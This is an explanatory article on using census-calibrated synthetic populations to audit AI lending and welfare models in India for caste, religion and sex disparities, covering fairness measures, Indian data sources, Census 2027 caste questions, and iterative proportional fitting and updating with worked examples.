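# Census-calibrated synthetic populations for auditing AI systems in India, and what matching marginals does not guarantee

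## What a bias audit needs and why Indian auditors turn to synthetic people

A synthetic population is a file of invented individuals, often grouped in households, that matches published statistics on a real population. Epidemiologists and transport planners use such files to simulate the spread of disease and rush-hour traffic in a city. Auditors can also use them as test data in a bias audit, which checks whether an AI system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. In India, the main concern is differences by caste, religion, sex and region, and real records that would let an auditor compare these groups are hard to obtain.

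A lender's model might decide on small loans using only the applicant's income and occupation. An auditor wants to know how it treats applicants from the Scheduled Castes, communities that other castes historically shunned as untouchable. The lender can truthfully answer that caste is not an input, but caste still affects what work people do and what they earn. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list surname, postcode, college, occupation and social network as ways caste enters a model without being an input. They also describe a similar problem in India's subsidised food programme. Its fingerprint checks used no caste or class attribute, yet surveys in Jharkhand and Rajasthan found that roughly a tenth to a third of transactions failed, mostly for manual labourers, the elderly and disabled people.

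To measure such an effect, the auditor needs the model's inputs and the protected attribute (the characteristic across which the audit compares outcomes, here caste) for the same people. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, work through the same case with a bank and ethnicity. They write a group's approval rate as a sum over every combination of inputs. For the Indian lender it reads:

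P(approved | caste) = Σ P(approved | income, occupation) × P(income, occupation | caste)

The auditor can find the first term by running the model. The second is the share of Scheduled Caste applicants who have each combination of income and occupation. The lender's files link income to occupation, and a public table may link occupation to caste, but neither links all three.

### Caste and religion as official categories

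India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025). Government affirmative action programmes group disadvantaged communities into three categories. These are the Scheduled Castes (SC), whose members often call themselves Dalits; the Scheduled Tribes (ST), tribal communities outside the caste system; and the Other Backward Classes (OBC), disadvantaged castes in the middle of the hierarchy. The state reserves quotas of public jobs and college places for these three categories, and everyone else falls under "General".

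Estimates of their sizes differ by source. The same paper, relying on a 2021 source, gives 25 percent for SC, 9 percent for ST and 35 percent for OBC. The 2011 census recorded an SC share of 16.6 percent and did not count OBCs.

Religion is a separate attribute. In 2011 about 80 percent of Indians were Hindu and 14 percent Muslim, with smaller Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain populations. By law, only a Hindu, Sikh or Buddhist can hold SC status, while a member of a Scheduled Tribe may follow any religion.

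### Marginals, joint distributions and odds ratios

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, 200 of them from the Scheduled Castes (the figures are invented). To keep the arithmetic short, the model's only input is whether an applicant has casual or salaried work.

| | Casual work | Salaried work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| All others | 280 | 520 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

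The totals along the edges are marginals. A marginal is the distribution of one attribute, or of a few together, summed over all the others, so a table of caste by district is also a marginal of a larger population file. The four inner cells, as shares of the 1,000, form the joint distribution, which gives the share of the population in every combination of all attributes. A subgroup is a set of people who share two or more attributes, such as SC casual workers or SC women in rural Bihar.

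An odds ratio measures how strongly two yes-or-no attributes are linked. Among SC applicants the odds of casual work are 120 to 80, or 1.5. Among other applicants they are 280 to 520, or about 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.8, where 1 would mean no link.

If the model approves 80 percent of salaried and 20 percent of casual workers, whatever their caste, it approves 88 of the 200 SC applicants (44 percent) and 472 of the 800 others (59 percent). The whole gap comes from the link between caste and type of work. Without that link, but with the same totals in the table, the model would approve 56 percent of both groups. An auditor who knew only the totals therefore could not tell a 15-point gap from none.

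An auditor who compares one attribute at a time can also miss gaps between subgroups. For example, a model might approve 70 percent of SC men, 50 percent of SC women, 50 percent of other men and 70 percent of other women. If the four groups are equal in size, the approval rate is 60 percent for each caste group and each sex, even though the rate for SC women is 20 points lower than for SC men. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that there are more possible combinations of caste, gender, language and residence than any test has the statistical power to compare. Someone who knows the setting has to choose which ones to examine.

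### Three measures of a gap

Disparate impact (DI) is the favourable-decision rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group:

DI = P(approved | SC) / P(approved | others) = 0.44 / 0.59 = 0.75

Demographic disparity (DD) is the difference between the same two rates:

DD = P(approved | SC) − P(approved | others) = 0.44 − 0.59 = −0.15

A DI of 1 and a DD of 0 both mean equal approval rates. The two can give different impressions of the same decisions because, when approval rates are low, a small difference between them can move the ratio far from 1. If a lender approves 4 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other, DD is −0.02 while DI is 0.67. It is sensible to report both measures along with the approval rates.

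The third measure, equal opportunity difference (EOD), compares only the people who deserved the favourable decision. In an earlier paper that shares the main title *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) define it in a form that for this lender becomes:

EOD = P(approved | would repay, SC) − P(approved | would repay, others)

Suppose 120 of the SC applicants would repay and the model approves 60 of them, while 500 of the other applicants would repay and it approves 340 of them. EOD is then 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18.

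Only EOD requires true outcomes, which here means whether each borrower repaid. Census tables don't record repayment, so a population built from them usually lacks it too. Even lenders have only partial data, because applicants they refuse never get the chance to repay. Most audits on synthetic populations will therefore have to rely on DI and DD, which show whether approval rates differ but not whether the model rejects reliable SC borrowers more often than reliable borrowers from other groups.

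Even with outcome data, auditors could still disagree about whether a system is biased. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with actual positives making up 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. They built a score for which any given value corresponded to the same probability of being positive in both groups, then applied one threshold to everyone. It missed 28.2 percent of the positives in the first group and 52.6 percent in the second, an equal opportunity difference (EOD) of about −0.24 without any prejudice built into the score. An auditor therefore has to say which measure matters for the decision and why.

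### The 0.8 threshold is not Indian law

Audits often compare DI with 0.8, and the lender's 0.75 falls below that. The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment practice. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend its selection procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, as the National Law Review explains.

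In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal statute on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda, which the National Law Review summarised, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

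Indian rules prohibit discrimination in lending without setting a numerical threshold. The Reserve Bank of India's *All India Financial Institutions* directions (2025) bar five national lending institutions from discriminating by sex, caste or religion, and ONDC's *Compliances Applicable in Relation to Lending* lists the same duty for lenders generally. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) recounts that in *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), a case about women and not about AI, the Supreme Court held that the government can discriminate unlawfully through a policy's effects, without any proof of intent. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the constitution's ban on caste discrimination applies to private lenders only through the state's duty to legislate, and no Indian court has yet applied it to a model. An auditor in India may use 0.8 as the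 threshold, but should label it a convention.

### Why the real records are missing

Firms seldom record caste. The Reserve Bank of India's *Draft Directions (RE-wise)* require a bank that lends digitally to obtain at least the borrower's age, occupation and income, but do not require caste. Banks are still the main exception, because the Reserve Bank's *Credit facilities to Scheduled Castes (SCs) & Scheduled Tribes (STs)* (2025) requires each bank to keep a special cell at its head office that gathers data on credit to SC and ST borrowers and sends returns to the regulator. Those returns track the flow of credit and do not cover OBCs, and an audit of approvals also needs data on applicants who received no credit. Darapaneni and colleagues find no performance data broken down by caste for any deployed system in India, and they warn that caste data collected from individuals for an audit could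 also be misused.

Another weakness of a lender's own history is that it covers only people who came to the lender. Respondents in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) traced gaps in Indian data to unequal access by class, gender and caste. The paper also questions the assumption that each user record represents one person, which fails when, for example, a family shares a phone.

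Census microdata, the records of individual people or households, would help auditors with caste and religion. The census office treats individual answers as confidential, and the Census Commissioner gave the same assurance for the 2027 census in March 2026, as Rediff's *No proof, no benefits* (2026) reported. Researchers can use anonymised samples only at approved workstations, and the Census of India's *Data Dissemination Unit* lists 18 of these at universities and institutes. The office has blanked out the district codes in the 1 percent national sample of 2011, and the sample's estimates are reliable only for whole states, according to the Census of India's *Sample Microdata of Census Enumeration of India 2011*. Even full access would leave auditors without income data, because the census does not ask about income.

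Auditors can work around the gap without a synthetic population. One way is to guess caste from names. Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, trained classifiers to do this for caste and gender, and had to account for people in different states writing the same name in different orders. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the decision being audited, they make a real difference between groups look smaller. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest sending the system pairs of invented applicants who differ only in surname. That works well for a model that takes names as input, but the lender's model does not, so both applicants in each pair would get the same answer and the audit would find nothing, even though the model approves SC applicants 15 points less often. To find that difference, the auditor needs applicants with a realistic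 spread of work and income within each caste group.

### The procedure in five steps

A synthetic population is meant to supply that spread. Neekhra, Kapoor and Gupta (2022), in *Generating Synthetic Population*, built one for several Indian districts. A typical record describes an 11-year-old Buddhist girl from a Scheduled Caste in a Mumbai ward, with a height, a weight, a household and a school. She need not be real, but people like her should appear in the data as often as they do in Mumbai, with the right schools and households.

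1. **Collect tables.** The auditor gathers census tables for the area under study, and survey records that show which attributes occur together. The Census of India offers around 200 tables for each of the 2001 and 2011 censuses, many of them produced separately for Scheduled Castes and Tribes.

2. **Fit.** A survey sample serves as the seed, the starting table. A fitting method, most often iterative proportional fitting, rescales the seed until its totals agree with the census marginals. The auditor then draws individuals or whole households from the result.

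3. **Add attributes.** The lender's model needs income, which the census lacks. The auditor takes it from a survey, matching on attributes that both sources share, such as age, sex and occupation. This usually means assuming that income has no further link to caste once those shared attributes are known.

4. **Run the system.** Each invented person becomes an input in whatever form the system accepts. For the lender that is a row with an income and an occupation. For a language model it is a persona, a short text describing the person. The auditor keeps caste and religion out of the input unless the real system would receive them, and records each decision.

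5. **Compare groups.** The auditor joins the decisions back to the protected attributes and computes approval rates, DI and DD, first for caste, religion, sex and region separately and then for the subgroups that people with knowledge of the setting have picked out.

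## The Indian censuses and surveys that supply the numbers

The auditor of the small-loan model needs to know how caste, occupation and income are related within a single district, but no public source shows this in full for any Indian district. The census leaves out income, and the surveys that cover household finances include too few households to describe a district well. The census figures are also 15 years old, because the pandemic stopped the count due in 2021 and its replacement is still under way.

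### The 2011 census

India's 2011 census counted 1,210,854,977 people, just under 69 percent of them in rural areas. Scheduled Castes made up 18.45 percent of the rural population and 12.60 percent of the urban population. *Assessing the National Surveys for its Representativeness* (Ravi, Kapoor and Subramanian, 2023), a working paper of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council, uses these counts as the benchmark for India's surveys.

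The census office publishes the answers as tables that each combine a few attributes. The basic one, the Primary Census Abstract, goes down to villages and town wards. It gives the number of males and females, SC and ST members, literate people and workers of a few broad types. Religion is in another series, which goes down only to sub-districts and towns. Further tables give details of industry and occupation, mostly for districts or whole states. An auditor can therefore see fewer attributes together for smaller areas.

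The census also has errors. After the count, the census office revisits a sample of areas to find out who the enumerators missed. In 2011, according to Ravi and colleagues, they missed a net 23 people per thousand, with rates of 20 in rural areas, 29 in urban areas and about 57 in Delhi. Children under five were the most likely to be missed, at 33 per thousand. A synthetic population that matches the 2011 totals exactly will therefore have slightly too few city dwellers and small children.

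The age of the figures matters more. A loan applicant who is 25 today was nine or ten during the 2011 census, so its tables on work contain no data on their generation as adults.

### Surveys that link caste to work and money

The India Human Development Survey (IHDS) comes closest to what the auditor of the loan model wants, because its interviewers collect religion, caste group, occupation and total household income from the same families. The University of Maryland and the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER) in New Delhi run it. According to the survey's *IHDS Data*, the first round in 2004–05 covered 41,554 households in 1,503 villages and 971 urban neighbourhoods, or about 17 households per place. Interviewers returned to most of these households in 2011–12 for the second round, IHDS-II, which has 42,152 households, so an auditor who works from it is using incomes as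 old as the census. NCAER's *India Human Development Survey* (2025) reported that fieldwork for a third round ran from 2022 to 2024 and that the organisers were still cleaning the data in January 2025.

Newer spending figures come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI), which surveyed household consumption from August 2022 to July 2023. The catalogue entry for the microdata, MoSPI's *INDIA* (2024), lists 261,746 cases. The results, the first of their kind in about 11 years, showed that average spending per person had risen since 2011–12 by 33.5 percent in urban areas and 40.4 percent in rural areas after inflation, according to The Hindu's *After a 11-year gap, Centre discloses key consumption expenditure survey data*. An auditor could scale up the IHDS-II incomes by similar percentages, but applying a single factor to everyone would mean assuming that SC households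 gained at the same rate as others.

The Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), which the ministry has run since 2017, is the most current source on work. It records each person's education, occupation and earnings, along with the household's religion and whether it is SC, ST, OBC or none of these. Earnings do not include other income, such as rent or money that relatives send home.

The National Family Health Survey (NFHS) has the best local coverage. Its fifth round, in 2019–21, reached about 637,000 households in 707 districts. The survey does not record income, so analysts use a household wealth index built from assets such as a refrigerator or a motorcycle. The sixth round ran from May 2023 to December 2024 in every state except Manipur. Madhyamam reported that it added questions on digital literacy and financial transactions, which could help in audits of digital lending.

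The Socio Economic and Caste Census (SECC) of 2011 was separate from the population census and aimed to cover every household. Chandramouli (2026) notes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that the government released its economic data but not its caste data. The released rural tables group households by the monthly income of their highest earner, in three bands, and show SC and ST households separately.

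| Source | Year and size | Recorded together | Smallest area with usable figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census tables | 2011; 1.21 billion people | A few at a time of sex, age, SC/ST status, religion, education and work | Village or ward for basic counts, district or state for the rest |
| IHDS-II | 2011–12; 42,152 households | Caste group, religion, occupation, income, debt | Large states |
| Consumption survey | 2022–23; about 262,000 households | SC/ST/OBC status, religion, spending | State |
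| PLFS | Yearly; about 100,000 households until 2024, about 270,000 from 2025 | SC/ST/OBC status, religion, education, occupation, earnings | State |
| NFHS-5 | 2019–21; about 637,000 households | SC/ST/OBC status, religion, education, asset wealth | District, for broad groups |
| SECC | 2011; nearly all households | SC/ST status, assets, income band of the top earner (rural) | District or below |

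### What nobody can look up for a district

Several links that matter to an audit are missing from public data at district level:

- Caste by religion by income. Without it, an auditor cannot check whether a lender's model treats Muslim OBC applicants in a district worse than Hindu OBC applicants.
- OBC status by occupation or income. Surveys record OBC status, but no national count does, so there is no district total to fit a population to.
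- Individual castes by anything economic. SC and OBC each cover hundreds of communities with different trades and different average incomes.

An auditor could estimate these from NFHS microdata, which cover every district, but the estimates would be imprecise because the survey has only about 900 households in each. If the SC share in a district equals the national one, about 150 of those households are SC. An estimate that half of them own some asset would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 30 SC households, the margin would be about 18 points. The real margins are wider because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours, who tend to be alike. The SECC tables avoid this sampling problem, but they omit religion and date from 2011.

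### How far the surveys miss the census

A larger sample would narrow those margins, but it would not correct for some kinds of household being more likely than others to end up in a survey. Ravi and colleagues measured this for two rounds of the National Sample Survey (NSS), the government's main programme of household surveys. One round covered consumption and the other employment, and both ran from July 2011 to June 2012, close enough to the census for direct comparison. All figures are percentages of the population.

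| | Census 2011 | Consumption survey | Employment survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 68.86 | 71.43 | 71.16 |
| SC | 16.63 | 19.03 | 18.85 |
| SC, rural areas only | 18.45 | 20.80 | 20.67 |
| SC, urban areas only | 12.60 | 14.62 | 14.35 |
| Aged 15 to 59 | 60.29 | 62.41 | 61.95 |

Both surveys had too many rural people and too many SC members, even after weighting. To judge how serious this is, Ravi and colleagues use a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

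survey share − true share = ρ × √((1 − f + CV²) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and CV² measures how unequal the survey weights are. The middle term therefore depends on the quantity of data. The last term, σ, is the spread of the attribute in the population, which for a share p equals √(p(1 − p)). The first term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which measures how strongly being in the sample is correlated with having the attribute. In a random sample from a population of India's size, ρ would be about 0.000027.

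For rural residence in the employment survey, the error is 0.0231, f is 0.00038 and CV² is 2.683. The middle term is about 99 and σ is 0.463, so ρ is about 0.0005, which is more than 18 times the random level.

The working paper then converts each error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to have an error as large. The consumption survey covered 464,960 people, but its effective sample size for the SC share is 240. Across all the comparisons, effective sample sizes range from 240 to 4,548.

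Those effective sample sizes are less alarming than they look because they only restate the survey's errors. The actual sample size cancels out of the formula, leaving an effective size very nearly equal to p(1 − p) divided by the squared error. For the SC share, an error of 2.4 percentage points gives 0.1663 × 0.8337 / 0.024², or about 240. This does not mean that the survey is no better than 240 interviews for estimating other quantities, such as what SC households spend.

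Ravi and colleagues could not separate the possible causes. The NSS chose its villages from a list based on the 2001 census, so it may have missed places that had since become urban. SC households may respond more readily than others. Some people whom census rules exclude from SC status, such as Christian converts, may also describe themselves as SC to a survey interviewer.

The census undercount makes little difference to the rural gap. The working paper argues that the true gap is probably larger than measured, because enumerators missed more people in cities. It is right about the direction, but adding back the missing people lowers the rural share only from 68.86 to about 68.7 percent.

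Economists had noticed the rural tilt before. In 2003 work that the paper discusses, Sundaram and Tendulkar estimated poverty separately for rural and urban areas and combined the two using projected census shares. Ravi and colleagues object that the projections were poor, since by 2011 India had already reached the urban share projected for 2016. They expect a similar rural tilt in the NFHS of 2019–21 and the PLFS of 2021–22, which both used the 2011 census to choose where to interview.

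For a synthetic population, fitting the survey to census marginals easily fixes part of this problem by forcing the rural and SC shares to the right totals. It does not correct the survey if its SC households are atypical of SC households in general. Suppose 60 percent of the lender's SC applicants have casual work, but the figure in the survey is 66 percent because interviewers find casual workers at home more often. Correcting the SC total leaves the 66 percent unchanged. The loan model from the earlier example would then appear to approve 40 percent of SC applicants, when the real figure is 44 percent.

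### Castes outside SC and ST: no published count since 1931

British administrators counted every caste in each census from 1881 to 1931, but the 1941 caste returns were never published. From 1951, independent India recorded only Scheduled Caste (SC) and Scheduled Tribe (ST) status (NDTV, *Census Asks 40 Questions. Why Number 10 Is A Battleground*), so no national census since 1931 has published counts for any other caste.

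The best-known estimate of the OBC share, 52 percent, comes from the Mandal Commission, whose 1980 report led to OBC quotas. The commission started with the whole population and subtracted 22.56 percent for SC and ST, 16.16 percent for non-Hindus and 17.58 percent for "forward" Hindu castes, the last based on the 1931 census. That left 43.7 percent as backward Hindu castes, or about 52 percent of all Hindus. The commission then assumed, without any measurement, that roughly the same proportion of non-Hindus were backward, which brought the total to 52 percent of the whole population. The 35 percent estimate mentioned earlier is 17 points lower.

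The SECC was meant to settle the matter, but in a 2021 affidavit to the Supreme Court the government called the resulting caste data unusable. Respondents could give their caste in their own words, and they gave about 4.67 million distinct names, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. The government said people had used clan names, sub-castes, titles and synonyms interchangeably.

Two state surveys have since done better by using lists of castes. Bihar's 2023 survey gave enumerators codes for 214 castes and one more for everyone else. It put the backward classes at just over 63 percent of the state's population and SCs at just under 20 percent. Telangana's 2024 survey listed 242 castes. An audit in either state can use that state's counts as marginals, but Bihar's 63 percent is a poor estimate for the rest of India.

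### Where Census 2027 stands

Enumerators finished listing houses in September 2026 and have already counted people in Ladakh and in the snow-bound parts of three neighbouring territories and states. Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026) reported on 1 December that the population count had begun in Uttar Pradesh, Punjab, Goa and the rest of Uttarakhand, which all have elections coming. The count there will run until 4 January, with revisions from 5 to 9 January.

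Elsewhere, people can complete the form online from 10 to 24 January 2027. Enumerators will go door to door from 25 January to 28 February and make corrections from 1 to 5 March (Ranjan, *Census 2027*, 2026). The government has postponed the count in Manipur indefinitely because of violence there. In an official background paper, it promises results as quickly as possible but gives no date (PIB, *Census 2027*, 2026).

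The form has 40 questions, up from 29 in 2011. Question 10 matters most for audits. In 2011 it covered only SC or ST status, and it now reads "SC/ST/Caste" (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*). Enumerators will choose SC and ST communities from an official list. For everyone else, according to The Wire, they will record whatever caste the person names, without sorting it into a larger group.

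Critics expect a repeat of 2011. J K Bajaj, who served on a government commission on dividing OBCs into sub-categories, describes the difficulties in an interview, *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* (Nair, 2026). Enumerators may record one caste as both Balija and Balaja. Kapu and Telaga can be two names for one caste, while Bhandari or Modi can refer to unrelated communities in different regions. Bajaj doubts that AI could fix these problems afterwards, and says census officials have no legal authority to merge recorded entries.

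He is probably too pessimistic about spelling. Language models are well suited to matching Balaja to Balija, especially when they also have the person's district and mother tongue. A name shared by two communities in the same district is harder to resolve, and better software would not fix the lack of legal authority.

Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, told Ranjan (2026), for an August explainer also titled *Census 2027*, that the form should have had a single column with the options SC, ST, OBC and others. The opposition Congress party instead wants a list of castes with codes, as in Bihar and Telangana. Its leaders point out that the government told the Supreme Court in 2021 that such a list would have worked better than the SECC's open question.

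Officials reply that a census should record what people say about themselves. They argue that if the state supplied the list, it would be deciding which caste identities exist. One official described the census to the Indian Express as "not a verification exercise, only a recording exercise". A minister, speaking anonymously, conceded to the same newspaper that the results would probably resemble those of 2011. Deccan Chronicle quoted a defender of the format as saying it was premature to raise doubts before the count had begun.

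The Wire reported that the social justice ministry had privately offered its central list of 2,483 OBC entries for the census, and later objected to an official meeting note that obscured the offer. Using a list would also have caused disputes. In Bihar, for example, the politician Jitan Ram Manjhi complained that the state had given separate codes to the Bhuiyan and Musahar, whom he regards as one community of 5.4 million people.

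### What an auditor can expect from the new count

The SC and ST marginals from the 2027 census should be as dependable as those from 2011, and 16 years newer. According to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026), the form also covers religion, education, occupation, digital literacy and the number of bank accounts a person holds. If the census office publishes tables that combine these with SC status, auditors of lending models will have joint distributions that the 2011 census could not provide.

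An OBC marginal is much less certain. *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026) explains that OBC is an administrative category, not a caste, so even a clean count of castes would not produce an OBC total directly. Someone would have to look up each caste in the central list for the right state or in the state's own list, and the two do not always agree. The total would then depend on which list they chose and how officials had grouped different spellings of caste names.

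Until official figures appear, an auditor who needs an OBC group can build the population twice, with OBC shares of 35 and 52 percent, and report both results. If the gap in approval rates differs little between the two, the missing total is not the main source of uncertainty. The questions reported for the 2027 census do not include income, so auditors will still need a survey to link caste to income.

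## Fitting a population to known marginals

An auditor who has census totals for a district and a survey that links caste to money still has to combine the two.

Suppose the small-loan lender receives another 1,000 applications (the figures are again invented). The auditor knows that 200 applicants are SC and that 300 can document their income with a payslip or tax return, but not how many of the SC applicants have documents. A survey of 200 people in the area gives a rough idea:

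| Survey respondents | Documents | No documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| All others | 48 | 112 | 160 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (4 × 112) / (36 × 48), or 0.26, so SC respondents are much less likely than others to have documents.

### Iterative proportional fitting

Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) scales the rows of this table to their known totals, then the columns, and repeats. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970) credits the procedure to Deming and Stephan, who published it in 1940 to correct sample tables whose true totals were known. Beckman, Baggerly and McKay first used it to build synthetic populations in 1996. Most simulations of daily travel have since followed their approach, according to Guo and Bhat's *Population Synthesis for Microsimulating Travel Behavior*.

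Let n_ij be the count in row i and column j, R_i the known total for row i, and C_j the known total for column j. Each cycle has a row update and a column update:

n_ij → n_ij × R_i / (current total of row i)

n_ij → n_ij × C_j / (current total of column j)

The column update slightly disturbs the row totals, so the auditor repeats the cycle until the counts stop changing. With more attributes, each cycle has one update per marginal, and a marginal can itself be a table, such as caste by district. For the loan applicants:

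| | SC, documents | SC, none | Others, documents | Others, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4 | 36 | 48 | 112 |
| Cycle 1, rows | 20.0 | 180.0 | 240.0 | 560.0 |
| Cycle 1, columns | 23.1 | 170.3 | 276.9 | 529.7 |
| Cycle 2, rows | 23.9 | 176.1 | 274.6 | 525.4 |
| Cycle 2, columns | 24.0 | 175.8 | 276.0 | 524.2 |
| Limit | 24.0 | 176.0 | 276.0 | 524.0 |

The survey already had the right share of SC members, so the first row update multiplies every cell by five. Only 26 percent of people in the survey had documents, while the target is 30 percent, so the first column update multiplies the column for people with documents by 300/260 and the column for people without them by 700/740.

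If the lender approves everyone with documents and nobody else, it approves 24 of the 200 SC applicants (12 percent) and 276 of the 800 others (34.5 percent), which gives a DI of 0.35.

An auditor without a survey could start from a seed with a 1 in every cell. *Previous Work*, a chapter of a thesis on population synthesis, explains that this amounts to assuming that the attributes are unrelated. IPF then gives 60 SC applicants with documents and 240 others with documents, which is 30 percent of each group, so DI is 1. Both populations match the known totals exactly, so the difference between a DI of 0.35 and a DI of 1 comes entirely from the seed.

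### What the seed contributes

Each update multiplies a whole row or column by a single number. That number appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The fitted table therefore keeps the survey's odds ratio of 0.26.

If the auditor fits to a census table that combines two attributes, such as caste by occupation, the link between those attributes comes from the census instead of the survey. The link between caste and income among people in the same occupation still comes from the survey.

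IPF also gives the table closest to the seed, among all tables with the required marginals. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(fitted ‖ seed) = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a cell's share of the fitted table, q is its share of the seed, and the sum runs over all cells. The divergence is zero when the two tables have identical shares and grows as their shares differ more. In the loan example, the divergence from the survey is 0.0042 for the IPF result and 0.0307, about seven times as large, for the table with 60 SC applicants who have documents.

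Deming and Stephan believed that IPF minimised a weighted sum of squared differences, but Stephan later found that it did so only approximately. In 1968 Ireland and Kullback identified the divergence as the quantity that IPF minimises, though their proof that the cycles converge had a gap. Csiszár's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975) closed that gap and extended the proof to seeds that contain zeros.

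Staying close to the survey helps only if the survey's odds ratios are right. In the earlier example, correcting the SC total left the survey's over-count of casual workers in place. Also fitting to the total number of casual workers would fix this if interviewers over-counted casual workers by the same factor in every caste, because the odds ratio would then be correct. If they over-counted only among SC households, the odds ratio would be wrong and IPF would preserve the error.

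Sampling error in the seed also carries over into the fitted population. The seed has only four SC respondents with documents, and a 95 percent confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 0.09 to 0.77. Fitting seeds with those two odds ratios to the same totals gives DIs of 0.13 and 0.83. An auditor who reports a DI of 0.35 without mentioning the size of the seed overstates how much is known.

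Another problem is that the seed and the totals may describe different populations, as they would if an auditor fitted survey incomes from 2011–12 to the 2027 census. Little and Wu compared IPF with three alternatives for this situation, including least squares, and *Previous Work* notes that the alternatives may do better for some problems. None of these methods can recover a change in the relationship between caste and income that happened after the survey.

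### One survey for many districts

IHDS-II supports estimates only for large states, so an auditor building a population for each district would have to use the state's table as the seed for every district. Each district then gets its own totals but the same odds ratio between caste and documents.

Beckman and his co-authors also offered a version that fits all the small areas together. It first fits the survey table to the totals for the whole region. A second round of IPF then starts from a seed of ones and uses the regional result as an additional marginal. The tables for the small areas therefore add up to a regional table that keeps the associations between variables found in the survey.

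This method does make an assumption about the individual areas, although *Previous Work* presents it as avoiding any. With a seed of ones and no table linking caste, documents and district, the fitted odds ratio is still the same in every district. The method only sets that common value so that the districts add up correctly. If SC workers are shut out of salaried jobs in one district but not in the next, neither version will show it.

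### Matching households and people together

Auditing some AI systems requires data on whole households. A model that screens applications for a welfare scheme, for example, might use the household's total income and the number of children. IPF can produce a table of household types, and Beckman's procedure then copies survey households of each type into the population, along with everyone who lives in them. This does not guarantee that the counts of people match the census, so the population could have the right number of four-person households but too few women.

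As Guo and Bhat point out, a table of household sizes counts households and a table of sexes counts people, so one larger IPF table would not help. Ye, Konduri and colleagues (2009), in *A Methodology to Match Distributions of Both Household and Person Attributes*, solved this with iterative proportional updating (IPU). IPU gives each survey household a weight, the number of households it will represent, and adjusts the weights to satisfy one total at a time.

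A scaled-up version of one of their examples shows how. Suppose a survey has two households, A with no literate woman and B with one, and the census counts 400 households and 300 literate women in the village.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Households | Literate women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Match households | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Match women | 200 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
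| Match households | 160 | 240 | 400 | 240 |
| Match women | 160 | 300 | 460 | 300 |
| Limit | 100 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

When IPU adjusts the number of women, it changes only the weights of households that include a woman. Two households of the same type can therefore end up with different weights, which Beckman's procedure does not permit.

IPU cannot reach a solution that would need negative weights. If the village had 500 literate women in its 400 homes, the two survey households could not reproduce that total, because each has at most one literate woman. A's weight would shrink towards zero while B's jumped between 400 and 500. Ye and colleagues stop at the weights that match the household totals, which here leaves the population 100 literate women short. An auditor should check for such shortfalls, especially in protected groups.

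In a larger example with eight households and 23 people, the average relative error across all totals fell from 0.91 to 0.10 after one round and to 0.01 after about 80 rounds. Ye and colleagues then ran IPU on two small census areas in Maricopa County, Arizona, with 280 household categories and 140 person categories. The average error fell to 0.0006 in one area but stopped at 0.04 in the other, where the household totals matched exactly but the person totals only approximately.

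These errors measure how well IPU reproduced its targets. Most of the targets were estimates, because the researchers had produced the detailed household and person tables by running IPF on a local sample. The test shows that IPU can satisfy both sets of targets nearly perfectly, but it does not compare the resulting population with the people who lived there.

*Pairing for Generation of Synthetic Populations* (2020) lists other methods for fitting marginals. Some accept a household only if its members do not distort the target distribution, and one reweights households and people by maximising entropy. In India, Neekhra and colleagues built their base population with IPF and also tried a neural network that learns to generate records. They preferred IPU to the network because IPU kept realistic combinations of age and sex within each household. They warn that without such a control, a generator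 could produce families made up entirely of toddlers.

### Turning weights into whole people

Fitted counts are rarely whole numbers. The loan example gives 24.03 SC applicants with documents, and a larger table may have thousands of cells with counts below one.

Simple rounding can remove the very people an audit is meant to study. If 200 SC applicants are spread evenly over 500 combinations of age, education and occupation, each cell holds 0.4 of a person and rounds to zero, so all 200 disappear. Ye and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Maricopa County, where rounding left 615 households instead of 627 in one area and 456 instead of 462 in the other. They added the missing households to the cells that had lost the most.

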